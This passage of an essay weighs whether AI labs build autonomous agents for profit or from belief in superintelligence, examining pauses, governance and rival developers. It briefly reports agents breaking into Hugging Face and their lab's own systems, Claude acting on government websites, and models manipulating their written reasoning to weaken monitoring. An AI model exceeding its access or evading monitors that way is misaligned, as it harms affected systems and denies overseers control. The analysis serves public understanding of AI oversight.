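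The agents did so well partly because they had a score to improve. Much of alignment has no such score, since nobody can easily measure how a model would behave if it were sure no one was watching. Pachocki himself notes that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. Automated researchers will therefore probably speed up capabilities research more than safety research. If capabilities research became four times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, safety research that started slightly ahead would soon fall behind.

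Labs also have to decide whether to trust AI agents with this research. Anthropic says in its S-1 that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also reports a warning that the company may become less able to measure how aligned its models are. Using AI for alignment research could still be the best option available, but that would be a reason to automate alignment research first, and OpenAI also wants its automated researcher to advance deep learning.

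Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is defence. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and someone who tells an agent to do harm may get more harm than they asked for. He thinks people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop hostile agents as they act, and invent new kinds of protection. This is plausible, but defenders sometimes need faster patching more than smarter models. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, and the difficulty became patching them fast enough. A more capable model would find even more, but it would help defenders only if it also sped up patching, and an attacker with a similar model needs just one unpatched flaw.

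The last reason is competition. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research toward self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Suppose two labs are level and one doubles its pace of research. After six months, the other lab needs another six months to reach the point where the faster lab is now, and the gap keeps growing. A lab that expects its rivals to automate research therefore has to do the same, even if it would prefer that nobody did.

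Pachocki seems to see the problem in much the same way. He stresses that he isn't recommending that everyone greatly accelerate AI research, and he hopes for voluntary slowdowns. A company gains little by publishing its chief scientist's doubts about whether its main research programme is good for the world, so these doubts are more believable than the promise of cheaper intelligence for all. But competition explains only why a lab that already wants to be at the frontier would automate research. Pachocki says that when OpenAI decided in 2017 to seek far more computing power, it wanted to be at the frontier and to "influence the impacts of AGI". That again reflects the founders' belief about superintelligence, though a company that wanted to be at the frontier for the money would have made the same decision.

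### Closing the loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the company's history into stages, from people writing code on laptops to agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. In the final stage, called "Closing the loop" and dated "20XX?", Claude could continuously improve future versions of itself.

Mowshowitz considers recursive self-improvement the core of Anthropic's business plan. He also reads the S-1 as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, Anthropic has presented recursive self-improvement to investors as a commercial necessity. That would be stronger evidence than a blog post, but a prospectus also has to warn of anything that might let competitors get ahead, so a company with purely commercial aims could make the same claim.

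Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose, "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". An automated researcher serves both sides of that balance. It gives the company better models to sell, which benefits shareholders, and it gives a founder who thinks superintelligence is coming a better chance of building it first. Management doesn't have to reveal which matters more as long as the project serves both.

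### What would separate profit from belief

Suppose a lab that cares only about profit and a lab that cares only about how superintelligence arrives both build an automated researcher, and both tell the public that it will cure diseases and make AI safer. The first should assign it to whatever promises the most revenue, such as cheaper models and better programming agents, while the second should put much more of it on alignment, even when that does nothing for the next product. The share of agents' research time that goes to safety would therefore be useful evidence of a lab's motives, especially if outside evaluators decided what counted as safety.

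The two labs should also divide their computing power differently between research and customers. Both uses compete for the same chips, and automated research increases the competition because agents can propose experiments faster than anyone can run them. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on computing for customers, so 60% went to research.

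The split for 2026 is much less certain. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.286 billion. Serving customers cost 60% of revenue in 2025. At that rate it would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the whole bill, so the percentage must have fallen. The amount left for research depends heavily on how far it fell. The table assumes that the bill covers all of the company's computing and that everything not used for customers went to research.

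| If serving customers cost this share of revenue | Computing for customers | Computing for research | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $3.3 billion | $5.7 billion | 64% |
| 30% | $4.9 billion | $4.1 billion | 45% |
| 40% | $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | 27% |
| 50% | $8.1 billion | $0.8 billion | 9% |

At 30%, Anthropic would have spent as much on research computing in six months as in the whole of 2025, doubling its rate of spending. Research's share of the total would still have fallen from 60% to 45%, because sales grew even faster. A falling share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company is losing interest in research.

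Even an exact split would need careful interpretation. Some of the computers that serve customers belong to cloud partners such as Amazon and Google, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the lab may be unable to move that capacity to research. Labs also account differently for sales through cloud partners. Anthropic records all the revenue and pays for the computing, whereas before 2026 OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the computing. OpenAI could therefore have appeared to devote a larger share of its computing spending to research than Anthropic, even if both used their computers in the same way.

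"Research" is also a broad category. After two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their finances to investors, Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that most R&D compute spending doesn't go to the final run that produces a finished model. Much of it pays for experiments at various scales, which may be steps toward superintelligence or ways to make a chatbot cheaper. A company that expected its revenue to grow tenfold would spend heavily on both kinds of experiment without believing anything unusual about the future.

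Changes in the split during shortages would be more informative than its yearly average. In one small example, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August for security reasons. Over the following week, the number of processors assigned to Astra fell by 59% in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI presents this as evidence that freed computing is put to other uses within research. Customers might have paid for those processors, but a week is a short time to reassign them, and a lab that expected the restriction to be brief would have had little reason to try.

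## What labs do when their motives conflict

Until safety costs money, a lab that puts it first is hard to tell from one that merely claims to. Safety began to cost labs money in 2026, when OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training, and Anthropic kept a powerful model off the open market and got into a legal fight with the US government. Self-interest could also explain each of these decisions, so it matters how much each one cost the company and whether anyone could have made the company choose differently.

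### OpenAI's training pause

In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the pause and several further restrictions. At first, staff stopped frontier models from running on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. The largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when the statement came out.

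OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. The cost of its new monitoring is easier to estimate. Automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and testing, adding about 20% to the computing needed to run those models. Unlike a two-week pause, this is an ongoing cost. If a monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

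The delay was probably short. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a lab made no progress for two weeks, then resumed at its old pace, its models' horizons would be less than 10% shorter than without the pause. OpenAI kept much of its research going, so it should have lost less than that.

OpenAI restricted Astra in August after early tests suggested that the model might be dangerously good at attacking computer systems, and work on it had to move to more secure computers. OpenAI reports that over the next week, processors assigned to Astra fell by 59.2% while those assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. That rise made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that Astra had been using about a quarter of the processors and that the total in use fell by only about 2%.

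The restriction therefore changed what the processors did but left nearly all of them working. It may still have slowed OpenAI down, because experiments on weaker models probably teach researchers less about the frontier. However, more than half of the Astra computing in the preceding weeks had gone to testing the new safeguards, so not all the displaced work was ordinary research. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the figures come from a company that wanted the restriction to work. A company that resented a similar rule would presumably try harder to get around it. A regulator who wanted to slow a lab down would probably have to limit its total computing, not just one model.

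The pause served both safety and OpenAI's own interests. Any company would stop software that was attacking its own network, and customers would be reluctant to give agents access to their systems if OpenAI couldn't control the agents in its own. Self-protection explains the first few days very well, but it is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI kept the largest run on hold after the two weeks ended, while staff looked for more evidence that the models were aligned. OpenAI was still ambitious, though, and two weeks after the August statement it set thousands of agents to work on the Millennium Prize problems.

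### What Anthropic's restrictions cost

Anthropic didn't join the pause. It said in August that it had no need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In October, however, it disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. The company considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

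This probably made the evaluations less realistic, since an agent may behave differently on a copy of a website. But a company that cared only about profit might well have done the same, because the change took no product away from customers and further intrusions on government websites could have led to lawsuits or regulation.

Keeping a finished model off the market probably costs a lab more. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an unauthorised group still gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it, using a contractor's access to an outside supplier's systems.

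Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue it gave up, but the amount may be less than it seems, because the company was short of computing power. When every processor is busy, selling a new model means selling less of the old ones, so by withholding the new one a lab loses only the difference between what the two would have earned on the same processors. The restriction also advertised the model's power and made it harder for rivals to copy by distillation. Anthropic's own researchers, meanwhile, were using Mythos Preview. A founder who wanted above all to reach superintelligence first might be happy to keep the best model for the lab's own work.

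Gizmodo argues that Anthropic's caution has paid off commercially, citing the popularity of its tools with programmers and businesses. Caution may have helped, but programmers probably chose Claude Code mostly because it was good at programming. Even if safety attracts customers in general, a particular restriction can still lose the company money.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is harder to explain as good business. The company refused to allow every lawful government use of its models, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it and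 violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

The refusal put government contracts at risk, and Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could also significantly harm its reputation, even if it won in court, and lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Any lost sales can't have been very large compared with its other sales, since revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of the year. But revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute.

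Anthropic may also have benefited from refusing. It competes for a small number of researchers, and if enough of them objected to building autonomous weapons, agreeing to the Pentagon's terms could have hurt it more than refusing. It may also have underestimated the government's reaction. But it kept refusing after the consequences became clear, which makes the Pentagon dispute the best evidence that Anthropic will lose money over a principle. That principle concerns how people use AI, though, so the company could hold it and still build more capable agents as fast as it could.

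Anthropic made the opposite kind of choice that same month, February, when Semafor reports that it dropped a safety pledge. Under its original Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be sure the model would be safe. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy if rivals didn't adopt similar ones, so the change didn't break its rules. But it had built much of its reputation on its willingness to stop, and it gave up some of that reputation to keep pace.

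### Calls to slow down

Four months later, in *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, Anthropic asked the world to preserve the option of slowing AI development. Clark compared the situation to driving a car with only an accelerator, telling CNN, "I don't have a brake pedal" (Quartz, 2026). According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. According to a summary from Fudan University, the company's reason was that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less.

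The day before, OpenAI had said instead that democratic governments must set the rules, rather than companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Both positions allowed the companies to continue in the meantime.

A lab's offer to pause if its rivals also pause has a low expected cost when they are unlikely to agree. Suppose a year's pause would cost a lab $20 billion if it stopped alone, because customers would leave for its rivals, but only $5 billion if everyone stopped. If the lab sees a 5% chance of a general agreement, the offer has an expected cost of $250 million, 1/80 of the cost of stopping alone. The offer may still be sincere, since a lab in the assurance game described earlier would make the same offer.

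At the end of July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, although ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the statement as a call to slow development.

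Employees usually take a risk when they criticise their company's plans in public, but these signatories risked less because many of their bosses signed too. The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. According to the statement, each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and some signatories decide how their companies respond to that pressure. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote more bluntly that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

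The strongest warning from inside a lab came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who wrote in his September essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He admitted that OpenAI's main method of monitoring its models, reading their written reasoning, was becoming less reliable. This is partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can now do more without writing it down.

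Pachocki wants governments and independent auditors to enforce safety standards that labs must meet before continuing development. He also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which goes further than Anthropic's conditional offer but leaves OpenAI to decide when it's needed. On the day the essay appeared, OpenAI reported strong progress toward its automated AI researcher but admitted that it didn't know how to get all the way to recursive self-improvement safely.

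Anthropic's S-1 filing in October, six weeks after Amodei called for a slower pace, showed no sign that the company was preparing to shrink. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic could use those computers to serve customers instead of training larger models, so the leases don't strictly contradict Amodei. However, Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that Anthropic will, on its own initiative, let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also thinks the company played down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

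Anthropic also warns investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It could largely avoid this by developing its models more slowly. Listing the problem as a business risk suggests the company doesn't expect to slow down alone, though risk warnings in a prospectus are weak evidence.

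### Who could put safety ahead of profit

Anthropic, like OpenAI, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can accept lower profits for the sake of safety, though the law doesn't specify how much profit to give up. Gizmodo was therefore wrong to write that Anthropic would be legally required to do what was best for its shareholders once it went public.

Anthropic also separated voting power from economic ownership. It created five classes of common stock and offered only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The details below come from the company's amended filing.

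| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Right to share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
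| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The founders' single Class F share keeps its majority however many other shares Anthropic sells. If all the other shares carried a billion votes, the Class F share would carry about 1.004 billion. If Anthropic then doubled the number of other shares to pay for computers, the founders' votes would double too. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't outvote the founders on general matters, such as electing the directors that the Trust doesn't choose.

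Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to stop the company from putting money ahead of its mission. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and are meant to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Because they choose most of the board, they could in principle install directors who would stop a release or replace the chief executive. One of their seats needs additional approval, according to Sharma (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*.

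But the Trust has less power than this suggests. According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees together can overrule it, so it would gain real control only after enough founders left. He also thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Outside shareholders can't easily make the trustees do their job either. To enforce the trust agreement in court, they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes continuously for a year and throughout the lawsuit. At the offering price, a stake that size could cost on the order of $100 billion.

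Anthropic's management makes most day-to-day decisions about safety. Under the current Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company has assessed a model's risks properly and whether its plans for the model are acceptable. However, according to Sharma, both the board and the Trust must approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems already pose similar dangers. This gives the Trust a say over the reasoning that Anthropic has used to justify staying at the frontier, but the founders could still prevail in a serious dispute.

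Anthropic also has the money to wait. Sharma suggests that boards ask what a 90-day delay would do to their finances. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion after fees from its public offering and a simultaneous private sale. That is nearly 12 times its third-quarter computing bill. If a delayed model held revenue at $17.0 billion for one more quarter, instead of the $5.4 billion growth seen in the third quarter, the lost sales would equal less than 5% of the new money.

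The fall in the share price could be far larger. A 10% drop from the offering price would cut the company's value by $150 billion, a loss that employees and founders would share. Some suppliers would have a second reason to object. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, also bought about $1 billion of its shares, according to Zinner. But strategic partners mostly hold shares without votes, and no outside investor can remove the founders' majority.

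Anthropic's founders therefore can't plausibly say that shareholders force them to keep scaling. If Anthropic continues at full speed, it is more likely because the founders think they should than because anyone ordered them to. They may be worried about their rivals, their fortunes or the arrival of superintelligence.

At OpenAI, the corresponding body is a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. Under an agreement OpenAI reached with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. This gives it more formal control than Anthropic's Trust, which shares power with the founders. Unlike Anthropic's trustees, who lose nothing if Anthropic earns less, the foundation also has a financial stake in the business. OpenAI valued that stake at about $130 billion, so stopping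 a profitable model would reduce the money the foundation has for charity.

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. He returned within days. The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but it would have controlled very little if the researchers had left. Employees who want a company to be more careful can make the same threat, although many of them own shares and would lose money if it slowed down.

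Fortune (2026) counts only three for-profit companies that have ever given a body the power to put a mission ahead of investors. The third is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which kept an independent board when the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it. Ben & Jerry's later accused Unilever of removing the ice-cream maker's chief executive over his support for political activism. Fortune calls the arrangement a spectacular failure, and Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, at Harvard Law School, named a paper on AI companies' governance after the case. Three companies are too few to establish a pattern, but at none of them has such a body stopped a profitable business and made the decision last.

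### Keeping a position at the frontier

These decisions would be hard to explain if the labs cared only about money. Anthropic continued its dispute with the Pentagon for months after it could have tried to settle, and OpenAI kept delaying its largest training run after the most urgent repairs were done. But most of the sacrifices were small compared with the companies' resources, and none clearly let a rival take the lead.

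In its Charter, OpenAI promises to help a careful rival project that is close to building AGI, which would mean letting that rival lead. OpenAI hasn't done this for any lab, although several now describe themselves as careful and say they are close to automating AI research. OpenAI can argue that no rival has yet met the Charter's conditions.

A lab that refuses to fall behind could be protecting either its sales or its influence over superintelligence. If Anthropic stopped for six months, it would lose customers, and its founders would lose their chance to show other companies how to build AI safely. At the recent pace of progress, a lab that made no gains for six months would end up with models whose time horizons were less than a third as long as its rivals'. Someone who thinks careful developers should build AI before careless ones do would find that gap almost as hard to accept as an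 investor would.

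## Do developers with other beliefs build the same agents?

OpenAI and Anthropic have customers and shareholders as well as founders who expected superintelligence, so it is hard to tell from those two companies alone whether commercial pressure or that belief explains why they build agents. Developers with a different mix of motives can help test both explanations. If only people who believe in superintelligence would build agents, companies run by anyone else should be building something different, and if revenue is the reason, a company with nothing to sell shouldn't be working on agents.

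A proper experiment would need companies that had not influenced one another and that varied in whether they held the belief and whether they had products. The real companies hire from one another and read the same papers, but they still differ a good deal in what their leaders say they believe and in who pays them.

### Microsoft sold agents while its contract ruled out AGI research

Microsoft was automating office work well before language models could do it. In 2019 it announced a tool that recorded a person's clicks and typing in a business program and replayed them, and in 2020 it bought Softomotive, which made similar software. This kind of software can copy 500 invoices from one program to another overnight, but it follows a script, so it may fail if someone moves a button. A company can want a better version whatever it believes about superintelligence.

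Microsoft's researchers released AutoGen, a toolkit for making several language-model agents work together, in 2023. In October 2024 the company announced that business customers would be able to build autonomous agents with its Copilot Studio. At the time, its agreement with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI independently and limited how large a model it could train, as Fortune (2025) reports. Microsoft sold agents anyway, which is good evidence that a company can want them for ordinary commercial reasons.

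When a company with other beliefs builds the same agents, this is much better evidence that it would adopt them than that it would have invented them. Microsoft (2024) called itself "a platform and partner-led company" and planned to build products on OpenAI's models. Without OpenAI, it might have gone on selling scripts for several more years. It had already declined to pay for OpenAI's game-playing agents, and had struggled to reproduce one of Google's language models.

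Microsoft's leaders have also become weaker examples of people without the belief. In March 2024 the company hired Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, to run Copilot. In November 2025, after the restriction ended, he announced a superintelligence team. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes him calling acceleration at all costs a "crazy suicide mission" and reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability.

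Suleyman wants superintelligence that is mostly specialized. In the announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *Microsoft Creates a Superintelligence Team in Microsoft AI*, he rejected "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy", but OpenAI's Charter made high autonomy part of the definition of AGI. If Microsoft built only specialized systems, it would show that someone can believe in superintelligence and still avoid general agents. However, Microsoft also sells tools for making agents autonomous, and Suleyman doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much when he describes the goal as AI that remains "controllable, aligned, and firmly in service to humanity". There would be stronger evidence that his beliefs affect what Microsoft builds if the company held back a profitable agent for exceeding some limit.

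### Meta's different vision led to similar products

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising, so it has less to gain than Microsoft from selling finished office work. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, nevertheless wrote in a public letter in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence*, 2025). In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he also predicted that the rest of the decade would probably decide whether superintelligence empowered individuals or became "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society".

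The letter's timing and Meta's recruiting are good reasons to doubt that it reveals what drives the company. The letter appeared only hours before a quarterly earnings call, according to Windows Central's *Zuckerberg's latest AI pitch isn't about replacing you* (2025). Meta had also recently tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, a start-up devoted entirely to building superintelligence, and had hired one of its founders. Researchers who care about superintelligence are presumably easier to hire if the chief executive says he does too. But Zuckerberg had already made general intelligence Meta's long-term goal in January 2024, so he didn't invent the ambition for the earnings call.

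PPC Land contrasts the vision in Zuckerberg's letter, in which people direct AI toward their own goals, with rivals' plans to automate economic activity centrally. Five months after the letter, Meta agreed to buy the agent start-up Manus. In *Muse Wonder*, the October 2026 post introducing its model of that name, Meta claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. If leaders' visions determined what their companies built, we would expect Meta to have favoured personal assistants over agents that do jobs.

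This isn't necessarily hypocrisy, because the two visions differ mainly over who should give the instructions and require nearly the same abilities from the model. An assistant that plans a family's holiday has to compare flights, fill in forms, notice when a hotel has sold out and change the dates of everything else. An agent that processes insurance claims needs much the same skills.

Meta was also researching agents before it began talking about superintelligence. In 2022 its researchers published Cicero, a program that played the board game Diplomacy by negotiating with human players in English. Like OpenAI's Dota agents, it had no obvious customers. Meta paid for it with advertising revenue, much as Google's revenue paid for DeepMind's work on StarCraft.

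### DeepSeek and Zhipu

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, financed the company with money he made from High-Flyer, an algorithmic hedge fund. When DeepSeek took outside investment in 2026, he decided to lead the round himself. Jiang (2026) reports in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* that this secured his control and that he repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI.

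信報財經新聞's *DeepSeek丨梁文鋒:公司長期目標是做AGI 不追求利潤最大化*, an article in a Hong Kong financial newspaper, summarizes Liang's plan as described in a leaked record of a four-hour investor meeting. Liang told investors that DeepSeek was not trying to maximize profit and would spend less on anything outside its core work, to improve its chance of reaching AGI. It would not concentrate on generating video or 3D objects, or on world models, which predict how physical situations unfold. He considered programming agents one of the most important directions in AI. In China, he gave general agents priority over specialized ones for finance and medicine.

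Liang thinks current AI mainly lacks continual learning, the ability to accumulate experience on the job. An accountant learns once that a client's invoices are always late, but a model has to be told again for each new task. He expects models that can learn continually to take over more human work and help develop better AI, and he expects robots to come after that.

DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026). If accurate, it is better evidence than a press release, because investors don't usually want to hear that a company won't maximize profit. Feng's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026) likewise concludes that Liang is pursuing an ultimate goal rather than short-term gains. But he didn't reject revenue altogether, and EconoTimes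 describes sales to developers and businesses as a possible source of support for the research.

Liang's plan is close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, with programming agents first and automated AI research later, so he is not an example of someone who builds agents without wanting AGI. His reasons may differ from theirs, though. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to use. Liang says this gives up some commercial advantage but makes the staff prouder and more united and helps other developers. A founder building AGI mainly to keep it away from careless rivals would have more reason to hesitate before giving the models away.

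Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, depends more on ordinary customers, and has earned most of its revenue by installing models for businesses and public bodies. It grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and also says it is working toward AGI. On 25 October 2024 it released AutoGLM, an agent that could operate a phone through its screen, for instance to order a meal. Microsoft had announced its autonomous agents on 21 October, and Anthropic had announced "computer use" on 22 October.

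Four days is too short to copy a product, so all three companies had probably noticed that language models had recently become good enough to operate software. This favours the technical explanation, but it doesn't mean the three efforts were independent. The companies could all have read about earlier systems such as OpenAI's WebGPT, and Microsoft was using OpenAI's models.

Some people in China want to develop AI just as fast but reject the fears that motivated several American founders. The Huxiu commentary that opposed an "asymmetric brake" traces fear of runaway machines to Western stories such as *Frankenstein*. Its writer prefers a tale from the *Liezi*, an ancient Chinese text, in which a king is furious at a lifelike puppet until its maker takes it apart to show the leather, wood and glue. The writer doesn't build AI, but a person can plainly think that superintelligence will never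 escape human understanding and still want their country to keep up, because AI matters to its economy and power.

### Safe Superintelligence has the belief and no product

Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. In its founding statement, SSI calls its goal "the most important technical problem of our time" and promises to avoid the distraction of product cycles. Sutskever said then that the company would release nothing before superintelligence, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*

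He has kept that promise so far. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) reports that the company has raised about $8 billion and has roughly 50 employees, but has released no model, product or paper. An investor claimed that a model would appear in August 2026, but none did. Sutskever also turned down Meta's offer to buy the company when it was raising money at a $32 billion valuation. He may have expected it to be worth even more later, but the offer would have tempted a founder interested mainly in money. Gross, then chief executive, left for Meta, and according to Sutskever the move let him turn much of his stake into cash.

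SSI has shown that a company can pay for this research without revenue, at least for a few years. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the gap in research computing between SSI and larger labs was smaller than it looked, because the larger labs use much of their computing to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised by then. In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA (2026) announced a substantial investment in SSI, along with computers that would give SSI about ten times as much computing power. eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) puts the investment at $5 billion.

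Outsiders don't know whether SSI is building agents, but Sutskever has described the kind of superintelligence he has in mind. He compares it to an eager 15-year-old who knows little but learns extremely fast, and who could be sent out to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel suggested that it would join an organization as a human worker does, and Sutskever agreed. Something that spends months learning a job and then does it is a long-horizon agent, so Sutskever seems to have arrived at a similar goal even though SSI has no customers.

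He doesn't seem to want to take the same route, though. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", although he thinks they could still bring in enormous revenue. He suggested that the answer might be not to build a reinforcement-learning agent "in the usual sense". He also complained that every company had become locked into the idea of self-improving AI, and said it would be better to build an AI that reliably cares about sentient life. A belief in superintelligence can therefore explain why someone wants an AI that acts in the world, but customers and current training methods better explain why that AI should be a programming agent trained on checkable tasks.

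Sutskever has become less sure about avoiding products. When asked whether SSI still planned to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe", explaining that it might take too long and that people may need to see powerful AI at work before they can understand it. The second reason could lead a company to release agents even if it didn't need the money. In a later announcement, NVIDIA still described SSI as having "one goal and one product".

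Staying out of the market hasn't freed SSI from the pressure to compete, either. Clark reports in *Import AI 467* that SSI's chief executive signed the July 2026 statement that described every company as under competitive pressure. SSI has no sales to lose, but it could still lose staff, investors or the chance to build superintelligence first.

### LeCun rejects language models but wants agents

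Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to start Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI. He thinks the industry's preoccupation with language models is a strategic dead end. According to SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026), he believes such models can't reach human-level intelligence on their own because they lack a structured understanding of the physical world.

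LeCun's interest in agents suggests that they are not only a fashion among people who work on language models. Fortune (2025) describes AMI's goal as systems that understand physics, keep a persistent memory and plan complex actions. LeCun set out his design in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, while he was still at Meta.

The design separates predicting from choosing. Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup across a crowded table. It considers many sequences of movements, and its world model predicts what each would do to the cup. Another part gives each predicted result a penalty, perhaps 100 points for a spill and 1 point for every second taken. A careful path that takes eight seconds gets 8 points. A quick path that takes three seconds but has a 20% chance of a spill gets 23 points on average, so the robot takes the careful path. After moving a little way,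 it looks again and makes a new plan, which keeps small prediction errors from building up.

A language-model agent doesn't need a separate model of the world, because it can write its next command directly. LeCun objects that a model learns little from text about how physical objects such as cups behave. Recent results weaken that objection. Clark's newsletter describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 could not get a four-legged robot to complete a set of tasks in August 2025, and people working with the model took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 completed all but one of the tasks alone in under ten minutes, although Anthropic hadn't made a concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. But Claude succeeded partly by programming the robot, so the experiment is weaker evidence about handling objects in an unfamiliar kitchen.

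AMI, like SSI, found investors before it had anything to sell. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old. It doesn't expect to have a product to sell for around five years, according to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*. It does have commercial plans, and Sacra expects it to sell access to its models, which AI agents used in medicine might run on. *AMI Labs*, a profile by Serena, one of AMI's investors, also emphasizes planning "sequences of actions under real-world constraints".

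### The cases side by side

| Developer | Leaders' stated beliefs | Main source of money | Agent work | When it began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Superintelligence under human control, since 2025 | Business software and cloud computing | AutoGen, Copilot Studio agents | 2023, after scripted bots in 2019 |
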